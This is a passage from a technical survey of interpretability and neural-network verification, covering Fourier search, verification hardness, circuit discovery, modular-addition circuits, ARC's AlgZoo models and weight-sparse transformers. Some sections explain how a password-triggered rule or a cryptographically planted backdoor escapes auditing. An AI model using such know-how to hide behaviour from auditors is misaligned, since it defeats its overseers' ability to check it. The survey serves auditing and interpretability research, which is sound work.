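With four inputs the search saves no work, because it estimates 18 weights to find 16 coefficients. But when the outputs are ±1, the weights of all the products add up to 1, so at most 1/θ² buckets can remain after any round, however many inputs there are. If the same function had 97 irrelevant inputs instead of one, there would be 2^100 coefficients, but the search would need only 786 estimates.

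### What the search needs

The analyst must be able to choose the queries, because each estimate compares two inputs that agree on everything after position k. A fixed collection of ordinary prompts would rarely contain such pairs. Masking makes these pairs easy to produce, but the resulting list is only local.

The search also treats every combination of +1s and −1s as equally likely. For masked prompts, this means about half the words are missing, unlike in normal use. A product with a large coefficient under this distribution may matter little on real text.

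Finally, the large coefficients must be few and carry nearly all the weight. The search finds the large ones in any bounded function, but the list's average squared error equals the weight it leaves out, apart from errors in the estimates. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* therefore requires that a small set of coefficients hold all but a share ε of the weight for a function to be learned this way. SPEX and ProxySPEX, two tools that look for strong interactions in language models, also depend on sparsity. Parity is ideal for the search because it has only one nonzero coefficient. An AND of ten inputs is much harder because each of its 1,024 coefficients is only 1/1,024 in size, and finding them all requires a θ so low that 1/θ² is about a million.

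The guarantee is also probabilistic, though making δ smaller requires few extra queries. *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) notes that a deterministic version exists for functions where the sum of the coefficients' absolute values is bounded.

### Rules that matter on very few inputs

*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025), an interpretability paper that draws on this search, justifies it on the grounds that large coefficients largely determine a function's behaviour. This is true on average, but an important rule can have almost no effect on the average.

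Suppose a network with outputs of ±1 has one extra rule, which forces the output to +1 when 40 particular input bits match a secret password. The rule applies to about one input in a trillion. Every Fourier coefficient is an average over all inputs, so a rule that changes the output on a fraction p of them changes each coefficient by at most 2p. Here that bound is 2^−39, far below any threshold an analyst could feasibly use.

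The search is also unlikely to find the password through its queries, because each query, taken by itself, is a uniformly random input. A billion queries have less than a one in a thousand chance of including the password. If none of them is the password, the search returns the same list it would have returned without the rule. That list contains every coefficient above θ, as promised, but it doesn't reveal the password.

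Choosing the queries more cleverly doesn't solve this. If the password fixes all n input bits, the outputs on the other 2^n − 1 inputs don't help locate it. An auditor has to look at the network's weights to do better than trying inputs.

### Proving something about every input

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied the problem of using a ReLU network's weights to determine whether any input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits. An auditor could choose output limits that describe a dangerous answer. Katz et al. prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm solves it efficiently for every network unless P = NP.

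The proof turns another hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each an OR of three variables or their negations, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute NOT a as 1 − a, and the clause a OR b OR c as 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c). The network then adds up the clause values, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is satisfied. Any fast way to tell whether the network can output that total would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

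The network's inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, so the construction also has to force each input to be exactly 0 or 1. The expression in the appendix of *Reluplex* doesn't do this, because it stays within its permitted limits for every value from 0 to 1. The theorem still holds, because the construction can instead require x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal 0, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1.

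This network's clauses are a short, complete list of its rules. A person could read a few thousand of them in a day, but even the best programs can fail to determine whether any input satisfies all of them at once. So a complete list lets an auditor rule out a dangerous output only if the rules act separately or combine in some simple way.

An input that triggers a dangerous output is a short proof that a network is unsafe. But some safe networks have no comparably short proof of safety, unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most researchers believe they are not.

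### Finding circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study the search for circuits in networks made of layers of ordinary neurons. They call a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if it gives the same output as the full network when all other neurons are removed. Deciding whether a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons exists is NP-complete when the circuit has to work for one given input. When it has to work for all inputs, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that researchers believe contains harder problems. The extra difficulty arises because checking even one candidate circuit means searching for an input on which it fails.

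The difference matters in practice because an analyst can translate the one-input problem into a SAT problem of reasonable size and give it to existing solvers. Adolfi and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for the all-inputs version. Both versions remain hard even for shallow networks. Accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest doesn't help either, because under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can always get within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum.

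A weaker goal is easy to reach. Suppose we delete neurons one at a time, in any order, and check the output for one input after each deletion. If the output is right with all the neurons and wrong with none of them, some deletion must change it from right to wrong. The neurons present just before that deletion form a sufficient circuit, and the deleted neuron is necessary to it. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. It may contain any number of other neurons that it doesn't need, and it may fail on other inputs.

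They argue that common circuit discovery methods, which remove components as long as the behaviour barely changes, are suited to finding circuits of this kind. That would explain why different methods find different circuits for the same behaviour, and why circuits that look faithful on a test set fail on other inputs.

Spare components, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small, are easier to deal with if there are few of them. For one input, the time needed to check that the output stays the same when any k neurons are removed from a set H grows exponentially only with the size of H. If H contains twenty neurons, it has about a million subsets, which a computer can test one by one.

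The theorems assume that the circuit's outputs exactly match the network's. They are about plain layered networks, although transformers contain such layers.

### Counting the cases

For a list of linear regions, difficulty starts with the length. A layer can fold the input space so that several parts of it land on top of one another, and a boundary drawn by the next layer then appears in every fold. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) uses this effect to show that, with d inputs and L hidden layers of n ≥ d neurons, some network has at least

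⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) · [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)]

regions, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. With two inputs and five layers of ten neurons, this is 25⁴ × 56, or about 22 million. Fifty neurons in a single layer can produce at most 1,276.

Trained networks have far fewer regions than the larger figure. On a two-dimensional slice, a network with N neurons has an estimated N²/2 regions whatever its depth, which is 1,250 for fifty neurons. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, also counted regions along straight lines and found roughly one per neuron, both before and throughout training. A neuron creates a new boundary each time its sum crosses zero, and along a line this usually happens only a few times.

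Networks with exponentially many regions are also fragile. One construction produces a sawtooth with 2^n teeth from 3n + 4 neurons, but when Hanin and Rolnick added a little random noise to its weights, most of this structure disappeared. In their work on activation patterns, they also trained networks on corrupted or random data, which should favor as many regions as possible, and the typical region counts were still close to those of untrained networks.

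But these counts are for lines and planes, and a list for the full input space could still be far too long to write down. Stargalla and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can reliably give a good approximation of the number of regions, and so of the list's length, for networks with two or more hidden layers.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

These hardness results are about worst-case networks. They rule out a method that is fast on every network, but they don't show that training produces the hard ones. Katz and colleagues proved properties of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, such as that a network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. Each network has 300 ReLUs and therefore 2^300 conceivable on/off patterns, but their program could ignore many ReLUs during the search. Researchers have also compiled some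 very small networks exactly into logical form.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it, partly because existing methods often return unfaithful or conflicting circuits. These failures are weak evidence, because a rough method can also fail on an easy problem.

Some of the difficulty comes from how a network is built rather than the function it computes. A tool called Relusplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing its outputs. It takes neurons that are always on or always off over the whole domain and makes them switch between the two. A network with simple behaviour could therefore still be hard to verify.

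Someone may also have made the network hard to inspect on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant some behaviours that no efficient method can detect.

### What current tools can handle

Developers compare verifiers, the programs that try to prove such properties, at a yearly competition. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

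The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, first calculates upper and lower limits for each neuron's sum over the whole input domain. A neuron whose sum stays positive or stays negative never switches, so its ReLU is linear over the whole domain. For the other neurons, the program encloses the ReLU between straight lines and calculates limits on the final output. If these limits are too loose to settle the question, it divides the problem into cases, such as one with a certain neuron on and one with it off, and tries again. The number of cases can double with every split. Fewer neurons switch in a small domain, which helps explain why most of the competition's problems allow only small changes to one input.

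The largest network in the 2026 problems is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its problems range from changing a single pixel to slightly changing all 150,528 input values. One set of problems covers every state a controlled system can be in, but those systems have only two to six variables, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The tools don't solve all of the problems that the organizers set.

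Even small domains can take too long to check. The verifier α,β-CROWN was run on six image classifiers trained to make proofs about them easier. For each of 10,000 test images, it had up to 1,000 seconds per classifier to determine whether slight changes to the image could alter the label. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, including 14% of those for the worst network.

Language models are much further from being verified. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they classify about 60% of images correctly. Their designers shrank them because transformers are hard to verify. One set of problems involves sentences, some of them requests for medical advice, but a language model first converts each sentence into numbers. The proof covers only a classifier with 128 hidden neurons that reads 30 of these numbers, not the language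 model.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. To catch errors in verifiers, the organizers include problems with known answers, among them 100 networks made from 3-SAT formulas. Rounding is harder to deal with, because many verifiers are designed for exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers. When an output is near the boundary between satisfying and violating a property, exact and rounded calculations can give different results.

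Verifiers check one property at a time and don't produce lists, but they can check a proposed list against the original network, as Hadad, Katz and Bassan did with circuits. The competition's new format for stating problems suits such checks because a single property can involve several networks.

*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that start from one input and compute a rule, written as a logical formula, with a proof that every input satisfying it gets the same label. An earlier method that encoded the whole network directly never finished on networks with more than four layers. The new methods worked on networks with up to 14 layers of 50 neurons, though some runs hit the time limit of 10 to 15 minutes per image.

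Much of the gain comes from fixing neurons in the on or off state they have for the starting input, which reduces the number of cases the solver has to consider. The formula then includes those states as conditions, so it remains true of the original network. On small networks that predict the risk of a heart attack, the formulas with every neuron fixed covered everything that the formulas with no neuron fixed did, despite these extra conditions.

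If each neuron is fixed as either on or off, a formula applies to only one on/off pattern, so a list covering all inputs would need at least one formula per pattern. The formulas are also hard to read and can take up megabytes, although a program can extract a picture from one in a few seconds.

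## Small networks whose logic has been listed in full

Researchers have written down the logic of a few small networks for every possible input without going through the on/off patterns one by one. Shi, Shih and colleagues did this most literally in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020), where they converted image classifiers into decision diagrams.

### Compiling a network into a decision diagram

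Their networks take inputs of 0 or 1, and each neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Every neuron is therefore a Boolean function. In one of their examples, a neuron outputs 1 when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

Trying all eight inputs shows that at least one of A and B must be 1 when C is 0, and both must be 1 when C is 1.

A decision diagram expresses such a rule as a sequence of tests. Suppose it tests C first and then A. If C is 0 and A is 1, the output is 1. If C is 1 and A is 0, the output is 0. In the other two cases the output equals B, so both branches can share a single test of B. The diagram needs four tests, compared with eight rows in a truth table, and sharing can save far more when there are more inputs.

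The diagram also makes it easy to count the inputs that give 1. Half the inputs that reach the test of B give 1. Working backwards from there shows that the output is 1 for three quarters of the inputs with C = 0 and one quarter of those with C = 1, so for half of all inputs. This calculation visits each test once, no matter how many inputs the diagram covers.

Shi and colleagues compile each neuron separately, connect the results the way the neurons are connected, and compile the whole into a related but more compact kind of diagram. Their classifiers tell two handwritten digits apart in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. One network separates 0s from 1s with 98.74% accuracy on test images. Its diagram has 5,900 nodes and gives the same output as the network on all 2^256 possible images.

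Several questions that are intractable for networks in general then take little time:

- how many pixels must change before the network gives a different answer;
- which pixels never affect the answer;
- which pixels can push the answer in only one direction;
- which pixels are enough to fix the answer, whatever the others are.

Shi and colleagues found that three white pixels in one image of a 0 were enough to make the network classify it as a 0, whatever the other 253 pixels were. Even when they filled in those 253 to look like a 1, the classification stayed the same. They also compared two networks that separate 1s from 2s, with accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. Across all possible images, an average of 11.77 pixels had to change to alter the first network's classification, but only 3.62 for the second. On test images, the averages were 4.47 and 2.61. The test-image comparison is probably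 more useful, because nearly all of the 2^256 possible images look like random noise.

Because the diagram is exact, it would include even a rule triggered by a single secret image. But it describes what the network computes, not how its neurons compute it, and a person would need a program to learn anything from its 5,900 nodes.

Size is the other obstacle, because the best general guarantee for a neuron with n inputs is a diagram of about 2^(n/2) nodes. The image networks avoided this problem partly because each first-layer neuron reads only nine pixels. When Shi and colleagues trained single neurons that read all 256 pixels, they had to round the weights. Rounding to two digits of precision kept accuracy at 98.6% for separating 0s from 1s, but at five digits all ten attempts to build a diagram ran out of memory.

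### Modular addition

Other researchers have tried to list the steps a network carries out internally. They most often use modular addition as a test case, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The network has 512 MLP neurons and about 227,000 parameters in all. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, which the network memorized first. It got nearly all the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking.

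Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them using

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching identity for sin(w(a+b)). It then gives each candidate answer c a score of

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

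The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower otherwise. With one frequency, the best wrong answer still scores 0.998. The network adds the scores for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Different wrong answers score close to 1 at each frequency, so the sum separates the right answer more clearly.

This formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies seriously harmed performance. Keeping only those frequencies in the scores cut the loss by 70%, so the simplified version was better at addition than the full network. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing their activations with the formula's values left accuracy unchanged.

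Nanda and colleagues showed that the right products of sines and cosines appear in the MLP layer, but they didn't explain how ReLU neurons, which can't multiply, produce them. They also left 79 neurons unchanged when they substituted the formula. Even so, they said they had managed to "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) called it "completely understandable".

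A second algorithm soon turned up. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studied transformers that give both numbers equal attention. These average the two points on the circle, and the score becomes

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The first factor is a problem when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to the centre and all the scores shrink towards zero. The researchers named this algorithm the pizza and the earlier one the clock. They established what the MLP layer computes by running it on every input, which again did not show how the layer computes it.

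Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for pizza networks that add modulo 59. Their explanation rests on the identity

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)),

where φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. Each neuron has its own angle φ and supplies one thin rectangle under the curve, so the layer as a whole approximates the integral. The weights fit this account well: a neuron's output angle is almost exactly twice its input angle.

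Yip and colleagues also explained why the clock formula fit the scores of their supposed pizza network better than the pizza formula did, accounting for 98% of the variance compared with 86%. Each neuron has a weak second component at double its main frequency, which contributes most when the pizza factor is close to zero. An analyst who discarded these components as noise would have reached the wrong formula for the network's output.

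The account doesn't fit every network. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and in 100 of them each neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier results in which the number of frequencies depended on the architecture, and different training settings led to different circuits.

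Later work has mostly supported the idea that these networks use waves. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a near-perfect match between a trained neuron and a published formula, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same identities in a network that generates images. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if the weights are cosines with random angles, the probability of a right answer tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. This agrees with the integral account, because many random angles cover the circle evenly. The proof assumes weights set by formula, so it doesn't show that training produces such weights.

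### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Showing that explanations like these are complete requires a stricter test than checking that they fit well. Gross and colleagues use an explanation to prove a minimum for a network's accuracy over all inputs. Their networks find the largest of four numbers and have one attention head, no MLP layer and about 8,300 parameters. According to their explanation, the head copies what it attends to into the output, and its attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in that number.

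The proof keeps the parts of the network that the explanation covers and assigns worst-case values to the rest. It then counts the inputs on which the correct answer still scores highest. A wrong explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false.

The proof that guarantees 95% accuracy relies on simpler sequences, which contain only the original sequence's largest number, its last number, and at most one other number from it. If one of these networks is right on all the simpler sequences, it is also right on the original. The program can therefore check roughly 64³ combinations instead of 64⁴ sequences. The proof still leaves out nearly 800,000 sequences, although the network gets almost all of them right.

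Shorter proofs can't cover every set of three numbers individually, so they bound the worst case for each part of the network separately, which loses information. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y, where y is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0, but adding the separate worst cases gives 0 − 10 = −10, because the first occurs when y is 0 and the second when y is 10. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before they take the worst cases. This raised the guaranteed accuracy from 35% to 70% with about the same amount of computation.

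Small unexplained errors are harder to deal with. Suppose 10,000 terms each contribute an error of 0.01 with a random sign. The total is typically about 1, but a proof with no information about the signs has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem with attention scores, which depend on a product of several matrices. One simple pattern in the product is about 600 times stronger than the next, so keeping only that pattern causes little error. But multiplying the matrices out is one of the computationally heavy steps that a short proof has to avoid. When they simplified each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up from layer to layer.

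Yip and colleagues had a milder version of the same problem. They tested every input and found that the sum over neurons differed from the true integral by 3% to 5%. Their proof, which takes time proportional to the number of neurons, could only establish an upper bound of 48% to 70% on the difference, depending on the frequency. The proof makes little allowance for errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancelling each other.

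Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations of how networks with one hidden layer combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, and therefore 14,400 possible pairs. *A Toy Model of Universality* had proposed that such networks multiply matrices that represent the rearrangements. Another team had argued that each neuron sorts the rearrangements into classes, called cosets, and treats all members of a class alike.

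Wu and colleagues found structure that both earlier accounts had missed and that explains why each had seemed right. To test their account, they built an idealized network that follows it exactly and calculated how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others. They then bounded how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. If the difference is too small to erase the right answer's lead, the real network must also be right.

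For 45 of 100 trained networks, this guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time needed to try every pair. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing. When Wu and colleagues inspected those networks after the proofs failed, they discovered that many didn't follow the proposed mechanism. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network, though they caution that an overly pessimistic proof can also produce a zero.

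Experiments that alter a network's activations had been much less informative. The group that proposed the coset explanation had run several, and the results seemed to support it. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that couldn't work that way, and the results still seemed to support the coset explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging explanations, notes that compact proofs test both accuracy and simplicity. Most other tests of a circuit measure only how well it matches the network.

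### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation may match a network perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example computes XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

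They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we raise the cutoff to 1.5. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings of this kind each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

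Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network also failed to identify a single algorithm. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", which use different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tested both by replacing some neurons' activations with those from another input and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both passed, with 159 perfect matches in total.

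As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of circuit explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that separates handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

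Some of this variety may be superficial. A circuit only had to work by itself to pass the test, so a circuit with a spare connection counts separately from the same circuit without it. The test also ignores what the rest of the network is doing. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter rules that require an explanation to account for every internal state and justify whatever it leaves out. They think choosing the smallest circuit wouldn't be enough, because it is hard to see why one extra neuron should rule out a completely different explanation.

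Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Other researchers have responded similarly to the charge that a method for locating algorithms in networks can misrepresent the mechanism, saying that its explanations still allow people to predict and control what the network does. Another possible reply is that toy networks are not typical. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models might be different, but think that anyone who says so should explain why the problem would disappear with scale.

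The pragmatic reply seems right for claims about outputs, since any of the 45,543 explanations is a complete list for the four inputs to XOR. Which explanation is chosen matters only for claims about the mechanism, as with duplicate circuits.

Decision diagrams avoid the problem because they leave out the mechanism. *BDD4BNN* (2021) notes that they can serve as a canonical form for Boolean functions, because each function has exactly one fully reduced diagram once the order of the tests is fixed. Two networks that compute the same function in different ways therefore have the same diagram. When explanations of mechanisms conflict, closer study can sometimes resolve the conflict, as it did for the rival accounts of rearrangement networks.

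### Models with a few hundred parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, released *AlgZoo*, a set of very small models, in January 2026 to test how far full explanations can go. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read one number at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons after each.

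| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in sequence | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | over 99.99% | full |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | partial |

ARC asks that an explanation lead to an estimate of the model's accuracy from its weights, not from test runs. For the ten-parameter model, the difference between the two output scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the model is always right. In the other two, the model is more accurate the closer the coefficients are to being equal. They agree to about one part in 2,000, which implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

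ARC decides whether this amounts to full understanding by adding up the coincidences that the explanation takes as given, in bits (one bit is as surprising as calling a coin toss correctly). The signs and rough sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, the comparisons of coefficients in four regions for 4, and the two near-equalities for 22, which makes 40 in total. ARC considers a model fully understood if the total is no more than the amount of selection that training needed to find the weights, and thinks this model plausibly meets that standard.

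Explaining a model region by region won't work for deeper models, which can have so many regions that the explanation would contain more bits than the weights. For the 32-parameter model, ARC shortened the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights.

In the 432-parameter model, ARC could work out what five of the 16 hidden neurons do. One holds the largest number seen before the latest, and another records how much the latest exceeds it. The other three compare the latest number with maxima, two of which leave out one earlier number. Leaving a number out changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a 99% accurate network by hand, but that network needs 22 hidden neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained model's neurons to them. Most of the trained model's other 11 neurons are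 densely connected, and the errors in the approximate descriptions grow as the neurons get more complicated.

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. This model has about 1/500 as many parameters as Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network, but in the larger network hundreds of neurons repeat the same pattern at five frequencies. ARC's standard also requires more than a good fit to the network's scores.

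ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-parameter model's accuracy from its weights as precisely as random testing would with the same amount of computation. People who took up the challenge have described more of the model, including how its hidden neurons encode the positions of the two largest numbers. But they relied largely on activations measured while the model was running, and the challenge requires an estimate from the weights.

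## Language models trained with most connections removed

ARC's explanation of its 432-parameter model stalled partly because most of the remaining neurons had dense connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent such connections from forming. They trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few incoming and outgoing connections. With so few connections, a model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

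### Training and pruning

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, trained to predict Python code. Training begins with a dense model, in which any weight can be nonzero. After each training step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks steadily, usually over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero at the end.

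Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to continue a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. Their circuits consist of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a single number inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry (a channel) of a token's vector. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search has four steps:

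1. Record each node's average activation over the training data.
2. Give every node a switch. Turning it off fixes the node at its average, for every prompt and every token position.
3. Train the switches, leaving the weights alone, to minimize the task loss plus a penalty for each node that stays on. (The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token.)
4. Adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

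Like Wang and colleagues, they turn a node off by setting it to its average activation instead of zero (mean ablation), so it can't carry information about the prompt.

### How one model closes a quotation mark

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An attention head computes a query at the current token, and a key and a value at each token it can attend to. It attends most to tokens whose keys match the query, and copies their values.

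In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening double quotation mark and another detects an opening single quotation mark. They write to two channels. The first channel is positive for both marks, so it shows where a string begins. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single mark, so it indicates which kind opened the string.

A later attention head uses the first channel as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the last token is roughly the same positive number for any text, so the head attends to the opening mark. It then copies the sign of the second channel to the last token, and the model closes the string with the matching mark.

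This description is slightly less accurate outside the task. Over the whole training distribution, replacing the query with a constant does about 18% as much damage as removing it, so the query's variation matters a little elsewhere. Only some of the circuit's nodes keep the same meaning on all kinds of code.

A second circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, allowed a stronger test. One head averages an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a stray open bracket in an earlier comment would cause an error, and that a very long nested list would dilute the average until the model wrote only one bracket. Long lists also caused errors in the unpruned model and in dense models of similar ability.

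### Circuit size and scale

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had the same training loss. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average across the tasks. They were still much bigger than the quotation-mark circuit, averaging hundreds to thousands of edges depending on the model. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day of work for each.

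The models have between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights, out of 7.4 million to 1.9 billion total weights. If the total stays the same, reducing the number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. If the number of nonzero weights stays the same and the total grows, the circuits get smaller and the predictions get better. A wider model has more places to put the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them.

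This improvement has not continued indefinitely. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues also found that training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

Removing weights after training doesn't seem to have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) finds that pruned vision transformers have slightly larger circuits than the dense model. The comparison is imperfect because the pruned models kept at least 10% of their weights, far more than the sparsest language models, and those that kept only 10% lost almost all their accuracy.

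### The cost, and links to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap but not close it, so they don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models. A later note about the project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the extra computation "terrible" but defends the method because a zero weight is a simple guarantee that two parts don't interact directly.

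Gao and colleagues hope to build interpretable models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and to use them as a guide to what happens inside larger dense models. Whether they can serve as a guide depends on how similarly sparse and dense models work. The two kinds tend to predict the same tokens poorly, though models can make similar mistakes for different reasons. Their losses on individual tokens have a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two dense models trained from different random starting points.

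Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, looked directly for circuits shared by dense and sparse models. They trained both kinds, with about 416 million parameters, to predict steps in simple logic proofs. The circuits of a dense model and a 75% sparse one had low overlap in their groups of connections, sometimes close to chance. The overlap in the attention heads they used was much higher, but it fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally ranked heads at random.

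Another approach is to train a sparse model to imitate a particular dense one. Gao and colleagues did this with bridges, small networks that translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids, which run the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other, for matching the dense model's output.

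To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues gave a four-layer dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's channel for the type of mark, translated the change through the bridge, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model treat "return True" as "while True", raised its probability of producing a colon, but less steeply. They call these results preliminary. The results show that a few of the sparse model's channels correspond to something in the dense model, but they are far from a complete list of what the dense model does.

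### Whether the circuit is what the model computes

Pruning searches for any small set of nodes that does the task, and the set it finds may not work the way the full model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this on two-layer models trained on simple English stories. The three sparse models had 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights. Their circuits were smaller than a dense model's on two of three tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was not as large. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found four kinds of evidence that they could be misleading.

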